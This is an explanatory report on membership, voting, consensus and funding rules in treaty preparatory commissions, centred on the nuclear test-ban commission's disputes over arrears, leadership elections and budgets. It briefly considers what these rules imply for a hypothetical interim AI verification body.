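# Membership, Voting and Consensus Rules in Treaty Preparatory Commissions, and What They Imply for an Interim AI Verification Body

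## What a preparatory commission is and which rules decide its fate

A preparatory commission is a temporary body that states set up to build a treaty's institutions before the treaty is in force. It hires staff, drafts budgets and rules of procedure, and buys and tests equipment if the treaty provides for monitoring or inspections. Once the treaty takes effect, a permanent organisation takes over the work and the commission closes. After the Second World War, governments that signed the constitution of the International Refugee Organization created a preparatory commission. Its first task, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, was to bring the organisation "into effective operation as soon as possible". The commission for the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions has lasted the longest, at thirty years, because that treaty has still not entered into force.

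Four rules most affect how well a preparatory commission does: which states may be members, who may only observe, how members make decisions, and who pays (including what happens to a member that does not). Every international organisation has such rules, but they matter more in a preparatory commission because most or all of its members are not yet bound by the treaty. A government that dislikes how the commission works can delay ratifying, usually for as long as it likes.

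### From adoption to entry into force

The first legal step for a multilateral treaty is adoption, when the negotiating states decide by consensus or by a vote that the text is final. If a conference has not agreed on a voting rule, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's substance. Only the clauses on matters such as signature, ratification and entry into force apply from that moment, because no state could join without them.

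A signatory is a state that has signed a treaty, whether or not it has ratified it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a signatory ordinarily has no positive duties under the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States and China, for example, are signatories of the test-ban treaty, but neither had ratified it as of PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020).

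Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound, usually by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General. There is generally no deadline, so a government has time after signing to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. States that never signed can often join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty may not bind any state. A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for this. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join, while the statute of the International Criminal Court and the recent agreement on marine life in the high seas each needed sixty. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, states adopted the text of the high seas agreement in June 2023,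 the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, and the agreement took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. On that day the states that had ratified it became parties, meaning states that have ratified or joined a treaty in force and must therefore obey it.

A drafter can also name the states that must ratify. The test-ban treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The commission is meant to prepare a permanent body, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), and uses the same abbreviation. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), 178 states had ratified by August 2025, far more than the high seas agreement needed, but only 35 of them were on the list. The entry-into-force clause therefore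 also determines how long the preparatory commission will last, although no one planned it that way.

### What the commission does in the gap

States create a temporary body mostly for practical reasons. A treaty that relies on inspectors, laboratories or a monitoring network needs them in place the day its obligations take effect, and they take years to build. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* says the signatories set up an interim organisation to lay the groundwork because the treaty organisation's activities were extensive and had to be fully operational at entry into force.

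A treaty need not provide for a preparatory commission. The signatories of the test-ban treaty created theirs by a separate resolution in November 1996, and the UN General Assembly convened the one for the high seas treaty. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) assigns the commission administrative tasks, such as preparing staff rules, a first-year budget and a draft agenda for the first conference of the parties. It also assigns many technical tasks. The commission must write operating manuals for each monitoring technology, run the monitoring system provisionally, draw up a list of inspection equipment, test that equipment and train inspectors. It must also give legal advice on ratifying to signatories that ask for it. The commission ends when the first conference of the parties closes, and its property,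 debts and functions then pass to the permanent organisation.

The chemical weapons commission completed this course. *Preparatory Commission Documents*, the archive of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists sixteen sessions between February 1993 and April 1997, when the convention took effect, and a May 1997 decision on the transfer of property and functions.

A preparatory commission cannot amend the treaty it is preparing, because the treaty's amendment procedure is not available before entry into force. States that want a different text have to negotiate a further agreement. The commission also cannot use powers that only a treaty in force confers. For example, the test-ban commission can train inspectors and rehearse inspections, but no state can demand a real inspection yet.

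### Who may sit and who may only watch

Membership rules determine which states take part in a commission's decisions. The simplest rule gives a seat to every state that signs the treaty. The refugee commission had one representative from each signatory government, and the test-ban commission follows the same principle. Under this rule, a government can help decide budgets and procedures for decades without ratifying the treaty, which gives a hesitant government a reason to sign. But the rule also excludes a government unwilling to sign even a non-binding text from technical work that might have persuaded it. Some commissions have therefore seated states that had not signed.

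An observer is a state or organisation that may attend meetings, and sometimes speak, but takes no part in decisions. Only members can vote or object to a consensus, so an observer cannot block a decision. In the refugee commission, the heads of three international bodies, including the International Labour Organization, sat "in a consultative capacity". Observer status can still be useful. Permanent observers at the UN have free access to most meetings and documents, according to the United Nations' *About Permanent Observers*, although their status is based purely on practice and the UN Charter does not provide for it.

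Governments take these distinctions seriously. On the last day of the high seas commission's third session, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded reservations about how the draft rules for the treaty's future conference dealt with observers, the quorum (the minimum number of members who must attend) and the right to vote.

### Consensus, unanimity and the vote behind them

Most of these bodies prefer to decide by consensus, which in diplomacy means adopting a decision without a vote because no member formally objects. InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as a spoken or written statement by which a delegation informs the meeting that it opposes adoption. A delegation that complains without making such a statement, or that stays out of the discussion, does not prevent consensus.

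UNCITRAL (2007), a note by the UN's commission on international trade law on its own procedures, gathers a series of opinions from the UN's Office of Legal Affairs on unanimity and consensus. According to the note, a vote is unanimous if nobody votes no, even if some abstain. Consensus involves no vote, and a state may accept it while disagreeing with part of the text and having its reservation put on record. France did so when the commission sent a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly. Its representative let the recommendation pass by consensus, then asked for a full record of France's view that the draft had shortcomings. A single determined opponent can block a decision under either method, but consensus requires less support because silence is enough. Some members may therefore never have wanted a decision that passed by consensus, though it has the same legal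 force as if they had voted for it.

What happens after someone objects matters more for a preparatory commission. Most UN bodies customarily seek consensus, but their rules also allow a vote. The legal opinions hold that any member may demand a vote, however many others would rather avoid one, and that an objection to consensus has the same effect. The proposal then passes or fails by majority. An objection blocks a proposal only where the rules formally limit the body to consensus, which the legal advisers called rare.

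The 2013 conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the trade in conventional weapons, could adopt the treaty only by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. As DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts, Mexico and several other delegations argued that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the support of an overwhelming majority was sufficient. Russia called this a manipulation, and the president ruled that there was no consensus. A few days later the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors had lost nothing by objecting at the conference, but they could not stop the treaty once its supporters had another forum, which a preparatory commission seldom has.

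Chairs sometimes override an objector. At the 2010 Cancún climate conference, the Mexican president declared consensus over Bolivia's explicit opposition, and at least two earlier climate texts were adopted while delegations were still asking for the floor. DIPublico describes denying states the floor as an abuse of office. It is also a poor foundation for a verification system, which depends on the cooperation of the states it inspects. The argument for pure consensus is that it forces negotiators to accommodate everyone for as long as possible, but it also lets one member "hold the others to ransom", a phrase UNCITRAL repeats.

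Allowing a vote when consensus fails is meant to keep members willing to compromise while preventing any one of them from blocking a decision to extract concessions, though members may be very reluctant to use it. The trade-law commission agreed in 1968 to vote whenever consensus failed. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. When it could not agree on parts of a draft convention at its fifth session, it put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them to a later conference. The test-ban commission took its first decision by a two-thirds majority in 2020, after 24 years, PassBlue reported. These records could show that the threat of a vote encourages compromise, or that members would rather postpone a question than force a decision. The two readings lead to quite different advice for designing a new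 body.

### How the votes count

When members vote, a matter of substance, meaning a decision on content, money or appointments, needs a larger majority than a procedural one. Under the CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), appointing the commission's executive secretary is a matter of substance and needs a two-thirds majority, whereas questions of procedure need only a simple majority. If members disagree about which kind of question they face, they treat it as one of substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise. A simple majority therefore cannot win a contested question by relabelling it as procedural.

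Present and voting means the members who cast a yes or a no; those who abstain are not counted. In the General Assembly's vote on the Arms Trade Treaty, 157 states were present and voting in this sense, although 180 took part. With *Y* votes in favour and *N* against, a two-thirds rule reduces to

*Y* ≥ 2*N*.

The blocking minority is the smallest number of votes against a proposal that defeats it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, it is 51 if all 150 members of a body vote. If 30 members abstain, only 120 votes count, and the blocking minority falls to 41. Abstentions therefore lower both the number of votes needed to adopt a proposal and the number needed to block it.

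### Who pays

An assessed contribution is the share of a body's budget that a member must pay under an agreed scale. The test-ban commission adapts the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Under the commission's 2025 budget of $139.31 million, a member assessed at one per cent would owe about $1.4 million. Members may also make voluntary contributions in cash or equipment, but a body that has to keep instruments running cannot rely on these when planning.

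A member in arrears, meaning one whose assessed contributions are overdue, usually loses its vote. The test-ban commission applies this penalty when a bill has gone unpaid for 365 days, unless it finds that the cause was beyond the member's control. The penalty matters little where members almost never vote, and the wording of the test-ban rule does not prevent a member in arrears from objecting to a consensus. A large contributor also has influence outside the voting rules, because the programme shrinks if that member stops paying.

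### What an interim body for AI would do

An interim AI verification body, so far hypothetical, would be a temporary organisation of this kind. It would develop and test ways to check compliance with an AI agreement before the agreement took effect. Its members would have to agree technical standards, such as how to measure the computing power used to train a system. They would test measurement methods, including against people trying to cheat them, and run pilot inspections at data centres in countries whose governments had agreed to them. The United States and China would both need to take part, because their companies lead in AI. Limits that left out either country would leave much of the relevant activity unchecked, and each government would have little reason to accept restrictions if it could not check that the other was keeping them. Inspectors would also need experience in American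 and Chinese data centres to know whether their methods worked there. If each member had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, two no votes from these governments would lose to four yes votes from others. If decisions required consensus, with no vote to fall back on, either government could block any decision alone, but so could every other member.

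## The test-ban commission: who sits, who watches and who may vote

Every state that has signed the test-ban treaty has a seat and one vote in its preparatory commission. The signatories created the commission on 19 November 1996, and its staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, started work in Vienna in March 1997. The commission now has 187 members, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States and China are members, though neither has ratified the treaty, and each has one vote, as does Fiji, the first state to ratify. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. It kept its seat because membership requires only a signature.

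Members may attend all the commission's subsidiary bodies. Working Group A advises on budgets, law and administration, and Working Group B on the technical side of verification. Only citizens of signatory states can work for the secretariat, and signatories receive the data from its monitoring stations. In return, each member must pay its share of the costs.

A signatory therefore gains little inside the commission by ratifying. Iran's delegation argued that the secretariat must stay provisional, because some nuclear-armed states would have less incentive to ratify if it behaved as though the treaty were already in force (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom*, 2026). The argument suits Iran, which has not ratified, but it has some merit, since the United States has enjoyed the benefits of membership for thirty years without ratifying. The main American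 obstacle, however, has been the Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority that President Clinton could not find (Bar, *Israel and the CTBT*, 2010). Better terms on a commission in Vienna seem unlikely to have moved many senators.

### Observers and the 2010 amendment

The monitoring network is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, some of which have never signed the treaty. Under Rule 5 of the commission's rules of procedure, a non-signatory that is due to host a monitoring facility may attend meetings of the commission and its subsidiary bodies at its own expense, but it takes no part in decisions.

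Pakistan, which has not signed the treaty, has used this rule. It is one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, and the treaty assigns it two stations. In 2018 a team from Vienna held its first official meetings in Pakistan, and the CTBTO said Pakistan's observer status had made such contacts easier. Pakistani specialists have also attended the commission's training courses and scientific conferences. Observer status has thus kept a technical relationship going with a government that rejects the treaty for now, but it has not led Pakistan to sign.

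Rule 5 also covers international organisations, and this part caused a long political dispute. Developing countries wanted to admit a Palestinian delegation, which was neither a state due to host a station nor an intergovernmental organisation. In late 2009 the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and China proposed a broader category of observer. In a leaked cable, *PCG 238 CTBTO* (2009), the U.S. State Department instructed American diplomats to get the question postponed until June 2010 and to vote against any separate motion on Palestinian observers.

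In June 2010 members amended Rule 5 by consensus. The new paragraph admits "entities having received a standing invitation" to sessions of the UN General Assembly. The Palestinians had such an invitation, though the paragraph does not name them. CTBTO credited a "spirit of compromise" carried over from a nuclear conference in New York that spring. Bar, writing that August from an Israeli research institute, saw the push for a Palestinian seat as a sign that members would bend their own rules against Israel. Israel disliked the outcome, but a formal objection would only have allowed a vote, and amendments, like other matters of substance, can pass by a two-thirds majority.

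### From consensus to a vote

A proposal normally reaches members in writing, and they may not discuss it until the following day unless they decide otherwise. Under Rule 26, they should then settle it by consensus. If talks fail, the chair can rule that the issue has come up for voting, but must then defer the vote for 24 hours and, before that period ends, seek a compromise and report back to members. If they still disagree, they vote, with a simple majority required on procedural questions and two-thirds of those present and voting on substantive ones.

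The deferral does not apply to points of order or to motions to suspend the meeting or to adjourn or close a debate. The chair immediately decides points of order, and members immediately decide these motions and any appeal against the chair's ruling. Otherwise a delegation could delay business for a day at a time by raising a point of order or making one of these motions.

The 1996 resolution that founded the commission refers only to an issue that "comes up for voting". When members wrote their rules of procedure, they added the words "under the ruling of the Chairman", which leaves the chair to judge when efforts at consensus have run out. A delegation that thinks the chair has moved too early may raise a point of order and appeal against the ruling, which stands unless a majority of those voting overturns it. A minority therefore cannot stop a vote if the chair is willing to hold one.

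The 24-hour deferral gives a delegation time to telephone its capital, but not enough time for a government to rethink a policy. It seems more useful as a last warning, after weeks or months of consultation, that members are about to stop negotiating. A sponsor who calls for a vote too soon may lose the chance to try again, because under Rule 24 members can reconsider a rejected proposal only if two-thirds of those voting agree.

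Rule 27 sets a separate procedure for appointing the executive secretary, who heads the secretariat. If members cannot agree on a name, they hold a secret ballot to find which candidate gets the most votes. They then hold a second secret ballot on whether to appoint that person, which requires a two-thirds majority. If that candidate fails, members may try the next one. The rule does not guarantee an appointment, because the same third of the voters could reject every candidate.

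Members had difficulty reaching the two-thirds threshold well before 2020. Five candidates competed for the term that began in 2013. Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Picks Lassina Zerbo as Next Head*, citing a former official, describes a series of votes in which the candidate with the fewest votes dropped out each time. After three rounds, only Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Alfredo Labbé of Chile remained. Zerbo won a majority in the fourth round but fell short of two-thirds. He eventually got the job and was the incumbent in a later, much more bitter contest.

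### How the United States lost its vote

A member of the commission loses its vote if it has not paid within 365 days. This is stricter than the treaty's rule, which will apply once the permanent organisation exists. Under that rule, a member loses its vote only when its debt reaches the total of its contributions for the previous two years, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The difference mattered to the United States, the commission's largest contributor.

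The American debt began when the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, decided in 2002 to withhold the part of its contribution meant for on-site inspections because it doubted that they would work. According to The Washington Times (2007), it withheld about $800,000 of its annual dues of about $23 million. Over five years that would be roughly $4 million, a small part of the $38 million the United States owed by May 2007.

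Most of the debt had more mundane causes. For 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million, citing cuts across its budget. It meant to ask for more the following year but missed an internal deadline for changing its figures. Money that Congress had approved also failed to reach Vienna in time, and the newspaper could not establish why. The administration's dislike of the treaty probably explains why no senior official hurried to fix these problems, but the loss of the vote does not look like a deliberate protest.

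Sources disagree about when the penalty took effect. The Washington Times reported on 23 May 2007 that the United States had lost its vote the previous week. The Congressional Research Service (2007) dated the suspension to 1 January, and its later reports use 1 January for subsequent suspensions too. The treaty's two-year rule would have let the United States keep its vote until it owed about $46 million, since its dues were about $23 million a year.

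Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the loss mattered. Most political appointees working on the issue were unconcerned, and pointed out that the United States would keep receiving data from the stations whether it paid or not. Intelligence officials and some civil servants worried more about the network. The United States could not put its own instruments in places such as Iran and China, but the commission could because those countries had signed the treaty. About 240 stations existed and another 80 remained to be built. One official told The Washington Times that no Americans could work for the commission until their government paid, although the founding resolution contains no such penalty.

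The concern about the network seems better founded. The commission decided almost everything by consensus in those years, so a vote mattered little, whereas the United States, which was withholding dues, was responsible for nearly a quarter of a $100 million budget. Officials in Vienna warned that they might not be able to finish the network, and that other governments might follow the United States in withholding dues.

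The United States regained its vote in 2007 after making two payments. The first, $10 million on 4 June, did not fully cover its arrears from 2006. A further $3.5 million around the beginning of October was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service. The total of about $13.5 million was little more than a third of what the United States had owed in May. It was sufficient because the 365-day rule applies only to old bills, so a government can regain its vote by paying those and leaving the current one unpaid.

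The commission suspended the American vote again on 1 January 2008, and the United States regained it on 25 February by paying $23.8 million. In a notice by CTBTO (2008), Tibor Tóth, then executive secretary, welcomed the money and said that the commission depended on American funds to build its verification system. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that a third suspension began on 1 January 2009. The penalty may have encouraged the United States, the largest contributor, to pay, but it usually paid late and only the minimum needed.

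### The vote of October 2020

By 2020 the United States could vote again, but it was undecided which other debtors could. According to *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020), more than 70 members were behind on their dues that July, partly because of the pandemic. Many countries sought the exemption for members that can't pay for reasons beyond their control, because the decision on their applications would determine who could take part in the upcoming choice of an executive secretary.

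Months of consultation produced no consensus, so members voted on three competing lists. PassBlue dated the decision to 19 October and counted 25 applicants, whereas Kimball gave 12 October and 29 applicants. These discrepancies may arise because the commission meets in private. The tallies below are Kimball's. Approval requires at least twice as many yes votes as no votes.

| Proposal | Countries listed | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
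|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group | All applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 | 84 |
| Russia | 15 | 43 | 42 | 14 | 84 |
| Canada | 9 | 52 | 20 | 16 | 40 |

The African Group made the simplest argument, that every country that had asked should get its vote back. Many applicants were poor countries hit by the pandemic, and some were at war. Some governments, mostly Western, replied that restoring votes automatically would reward non-payment, and the European Union called timely payment "crucial" to the verification system. The dispute was partly about principle and probably also about votes in the coming election, since the incumbent was from Burkina Faso and several Western governments wanted him replaced.

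Russia proposed a compromise list of countries that had paid part of what they owed or had negotiated a payment plan, plus Yemen, which was in a civil war. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, told PassBlue that the list followed criteria members had agreed on in July. The United States strongly opposed the proposal, apparently because the countries with payment plans included Iran. European countries were split, with France and Germany voting for the Russian list. Kimball reports that Switzerland also voted for it, while PassBlue names Austria and Greece.

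Canada's shorter list, which the United States and Britain supported, was the only one to pass. It named Afghanistan, Botswana, Comoros, Ecuador, Libya, Panama, Peru, Sudan and Yemen. Botswana had paid before the vote and recovered its rights automatically, so the decision restored the rights of the other eight. Ulyanov called the outcome "politically motivated" but accepted it and said it was time to hear the candidates.

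PassBlue calls this the commission's first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority. That is fair if it means a disputed question of policy, though members had already voted in the contest for executive secretary.

The procedure worked in that it ended a dispute that consensus could not, and the losing side stayed and took part in the election. But it also let 52 of the 184 states that had signed by then settle the matter for everyone. That may be tolerable for deciding who votes in one election, but it is much less certain that Russia, or the United States had it lost, would have accepted a similar defeat over inspection powers or access to sensitive data.

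### The leadership contest

Australia had nominated Robert Floyd, the head of its nuclear safeguards office. Zerbo had told the commission's chair in June 2020 that he was available for a third term if members wanted him. Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States were among those opposed to a third term. They argued that the process should be open and transparent, and they did not want to set a precedent for other international bodies, most of which keep to two terms. Floyd's supporters added that nobody from the Indo-Pacific had held the post.

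Arms Control Today's *Pandemic Delays CTBTO Leadership Vote* (2020) reported that a lockdown in Vienna forced members to postpone the election planned for late November. When they voted in December, Floyd was far ahead of Zerbo but one vote short of two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*. The narrow shortfall made the October dispute over debtors look more important, because Russia's list had about six more names than Canada's. A few more voters could have put Floyd over the threshold or further below it, but the ballots were secret, so the effect can't be known.

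No one had been appointed, so the chair reopened nominations until 5 February 2021. Australia nominated Floyd again, and Zerbo again confirmed he was willing to serve. A new chair, Ivo Šrámek of the Czech Republic, spent the early months of the year seeking consensus on how to proceed. By mid-May, according to *Stop Muddying the Waters on the Appointment of the Executive Secretary* (Rauf, 2021), diplomats had been feuding for "the better part of a year".

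Members appointed Floyd on 20 May 2021, in the fifth round of voting. He received 96 votes in favour and 48 against, with 2 abstentions, according to figures he posted and The New Daily reproduced in *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body* (2021). His support was exactly two-thirds of the votes for or against, so he would have failed again if one supporter had abstained or one abstainer had voted no.

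By Kimball's count, the October decision had brought the number of members with voting rights to 123, yet 146 voted in May. Some twenty governments must have paid their debts or obtained exemptions in between. The penalty for arrears may therefore get some governments to pay after all when an election is close and they care who wins, although a new budget year could also account for some of the payments.

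The first contest took almost a year, from Zerbo's letter to the final ballot, and ended about ten weeks before the post would have fallen vacant. Members later reappointed Floyd for a second term that runs through 2029.

### The empty vice-chair

Some decisions never reach the plenary, the meeting of all members, in a form it could vote on. Rule 8 divides members into six geographical regions. The commission elects six vice-chairs, one on the recommendation of each region, and the post of chair rotates among the regions every year. In June 2026 the Middle East and South Asia group again put nobody forward. The European Union regretted this in the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026), from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, as it had the previous November.

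The cause is a dispute between Iran and Israel that has lasted for most of the commission's life. The treaty places both countries in this group. Bar explained in 2010 that the group did not function because Iran refused to take part in any group that included Israel. *Iran protests over Israel being in Middle East group in CTBT* (Karimov, 2016) reports a similar account from an Iranian foreign ministry official, who objected to Western insistence on putting Israel there and said that the group's members did not recognise its legitimacy. The dispute was unlikely to ease in 2026. In its statement to the June session, Iran did not mention the vacant post, but it accused Israel and the United States of starting a second war against it in February.

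The vacancy has probably cost the region more than a deputy's title. Algeria chaired the commission in 2020 and the Czech Republic in 2021, and the same two regions, Africa and Eastern Europe, took the chair again in 2025 and 2026. A rotation among six regions should take six years, but this one took five. One region must have missed its turn, most likely the one that cannot agree on a name. (Latin America and the Caribbean also had no vice-chair among those elected for 2026, but the European Union did not describe that as a recurring problem.)

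A two-thirds majority in the plenary cannot easily solve this. Members can vote on a candidate, but under Rule 8 the candidate has to come from the region, and Iran's refusal alone has kept the region from meeting. The plenary could amend Rule 8 to fill the post another way, but it could not move Israel to a friendlier group, because the treaty fixes the regions and nobody can amend it before it enters into force.

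A vice-chair's main duty is to stand in when the chair is away, so the commission can work with fewer than six. A regional group that cannot meet would be a bigger problem for the permanent organisation, because the treaty provides for an executive council whose members come from the same regions, and the group could not choose its representatives in the usual way. Israel has treated this as a reason for caution since at least 1999, when it listed its equal status in the regional group among the factors that would decide whether it ratified, in a statement preserved by the Federation of American Scientists. Israel and Iran are both among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

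## The test-ban commission: budgets and technical decisions by consensus

Members of the test-ban commission rarely vote, even on money. They could pass a budget by a two-thirds majority, but they usually keep negotiating until they reach consensus. Governments that want to spend more have less leverage in these talks, because the monitoring network needs money every year and a deadlock would hurt those governments most. Japan's ambassador told the other members that without consensus on the budget the commission's work "cannot endure", and he did not mention the possibility of a vote (Kaifu, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Mr. Atsushi KAIFU at the 65th Session*).

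### From the secretariat's draft to the plenary

The commission budgets for two years at a time and updates the figures for the second year. The secretariat writes the first draft. The Advisory Group, which specialises in finance and administration, comments on it and makes recommendations. Working Group A then negotiates the draft and makes a recommendation to the plenary, which adopts the budget. The secretariat revises its proposal between meetings as objections come in.

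Work on the 2026–27 budget took most of 2025. In February the two working groups met jointly to discuss the long-term upkeep of the monitoring network, according to *Philippines Co-Chairs Joint Working Group Meeting of the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2025). The Advisory Group met in early May. Later that month Working Group A spent two days on upkeep costs and the proposed budget, with more than a hundred members taking part, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). Both groups met again in the autumn. By October the secretariat had revised its final draft once, and it sent a second revision to the plenary in November.

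A member therefore has several chances to object before the plenary meets. Most objections probably change the draft early and never appear in a vote count, so outsiders cannot easily learn what each member wanted.

### The frozen budget for 2026 and 2027

Zero nominal growth holds a budget at the same cash figure, so inflation reduces what it buys, while zero real growth lets the budget rise with prices. Japan argued for zero nominal growth in October 2025, citing budgetary constraints in *Statement by Ambassador Mr. Atsushi KAIFU at the 68th Session* (Kaifu, 2025), though it accepted that the network had to remain effective and acknowledged a "divergence of views" among members. The developing countries and China, speaking as the G-77 (2025), preferred zero real growth "where feasible", with further savings and steady funding for training.

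Working Group A recommended zero nominal growth in the budget. The EU accepted this but agreed with Floyd, the executive secretary, that it would have consequences for the upkeep of the network (*EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session*, 2025). Australia also accepted it, with regret. Of these governments, only Japan publicly defended the freeze. Other members probably supported it too, since Japan would have struggled to hold back all the others by itself, and a Philippine notice referred to "widely disparate views on the budget level" (*Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 2025).

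The budget for 2026 was $80,615,700 plus €58,693,100. The commission counts a euro as a dollar when adding the two, which gives a total of $139,308,800, the same as in 2025. According to the G-77 (2026), the secretariat expected the prices it pays to rise by 2.2 per cent on average in 2027. At that rate, a frozen budget loses about $3 million in purchasing power in a year. The loss is small at first but accumulates, and it leaves no room for replacing old equipment.

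Members refused to raise the budget, then used money they had already paid to fund some of the work the increase would have covered. The commission had a cash surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it. CTBTO reported that $9.9 million of this went to station upkeep and $2.3 million to training. A finance ministry probably finds it easier to forgo a refund than to approve a larger bill, and a forgone refund does not raise the starting point for the next budget. But it provides money only once, and the commission was about to run short of cash.

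### What the extra meeting days were for

In 2025, the commission met on three days outside its regular session schedule. It resumed an earlier session on 12 May, finished its June session on 7 November, and met again on 14 November, two days after its last session of the year was due to end. The dates of several appointments suggest that the extra meetings were about those appointments rather than the budget.

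Peter Potman of the Netherlands began a term as vice-chair of Working Group A on 12 May. Rashmi Rajyaguru of Britain chairs the Advisory Group for a three-year term that ends on 6 November 2028. In June, members failed to choose an external auditor from several nominations. The G-77 (2025) wanted a developing country to get the job but asked for a decision by consensus.

By October Kenya's auditor-general had majority support, according to the G-77, but members still did not vote on the appointment. They had reached agreement by 10 November, when Australia thanked the chair for finding a way to consensus and for formally concluding the June session (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting*, 2025). Members took almost five months to appoint an auditor whom most of them wanted. The G-77 later said that members had discussed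 the procedure for the appointment and insisted that they alone should evaluate candidates, so the argument may have been about more than Kenya.

The budget talks were hard but ended on time. The Philippine notice reporting the budget's approval is dated 11 November, so the budget is also an unlikely reason for the meeting on 14 November. A dispute over the secretariat's directors was still open. Floyd had recommended reappointing two of them, and the EU expressed "strong disappointment" that one recommendation related to Russia.

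### Unpaid dues and the 2027 budget

Late payment did more immediate damage than the budget freeze. By 31 December 2025 the commission had collected 84.3 per cent of the dollar portion of that year's contributions, down from 95.4 per cent a year earlier, and 83.5 per cent of the euro portion, down from 93.4 per cent. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. If the contributions due matched the budget, about $12.8 million and €9.5 million were unpaid. That is roughly seven times what a frozen budget would lose to inflation in a year.

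CTBTO's annual report does not name the late payers. One large contributor could account for the whole shortfall of about $22 million, since the United States alone paid $29 million in a typical recent year, according to DiNanno's *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*. The largest debtors to the UN's own budget in 2026 included the United States ($2.04 billion), China ($429 million) and Japan ($152 million), according to the United Nations. The US debt to the UN makes it reasonable to suspect that the United States also paid CTBTO late, but it is not evidence that it did.

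The position improved only slightly in early 2026. In May the EU asked the secretariat what it would do if contributions stayed unpaid (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026). By late August the G-77 (2026) was calling the situation a "liquidity crisis", and the secretariat had started cash-saving measures.

The secretariat's first draft of the 2027 budget kept the total at $139.3 million and gave 79.6 per cent, or about $111 million, to verification. The EU supported this draft, but Working Group A asked for an updated version, as the EU noted in its June statement, published by the EEAS. The secretariat presented the update in July, and the EU supported that too, according to the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026). Working Group A was scheduled to meet again on 19–21 October and the plenary on 25–27 November, according to the CTBTO's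 *Schedule of Sessions*.

Members had already frozen the total budget for both years, so they could argue only about how to divide it. The G-77 wants a balance between monitoring stations, the data centre and on-site inspections, and steady funding for training in developing countries. The EU wants the stations to keep priority. At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 33 staff working on inspections, compared with 78 on the stations and 103 at the data centre, so a strict balance would require a large shift of resources.

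### How Working Group B settles technical questions

Working Group B meets twice a year, for about a week and a half each time. National experts also hold technical meetings and exchange views on an online forum. The group, like Working Group A, seeks consensus on proposals from the secretariat or from smaller groups of experts.

In 2025 the commission agreed to replace the software its data centre uses to compare signals from seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound stations and work out which of them probably came from the same event. Human analysts then correct the resulting list of events. The secretariat wanted to generate the list with NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that weighs the signals arriving across the whole network against what is known from past events. A group of waveform experts reviewed six presentations and recommended the change, and Working Group B accepted it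 at its session in late August and early September. Consensus seems to have been easy to reach because analysts would still check every result and no government had to admit anyone to its territory.

Members have since become more curious about such tools. In 2026 the group asked the secretariat to report on its current and possible uses of artificial intelligence. The G-77 insisted that these uses be transparent and that the secretariat consult members about them.

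Measurements of radioactive xenon have proved harder. An underground nuclear explosion can leak this gas, but reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it, so analysts need to know how much is normally in the air. An EU-funded project has studied this background since 2008. In 2025 the commission had three transportable detectors running in Japan and had just moved one to Fukuoka.

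Members have decided that the secretariat may not start another measuring campaign until they agree on guidance for this work. The G-77 called for that guidance "as a matter of priority" in November 2025 (*Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the 65th Session*, 2025) and repeated the request the following June (*Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the 66th Session*, 2026). In August members still had not finished the guidance, and the secretariat confirmed that it would start no new campaigns. Some governments may be wary because a detector near a border also records what a neighbour's reactors release.

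The effect of a deadlock depends on what happens in the meantime. If Working Group B had failed to agree on NET-VISA, the data centre would have kept using its old program. Without agreement on xenon, no new campaigns can start, so a member that dislikes them has little reason to hurry. Work on the permanent detectors has continued despite the dispute. The commission installed five new-generation xenon systems in 2025 and had 26 of a planned 40 certified by the end of the year.

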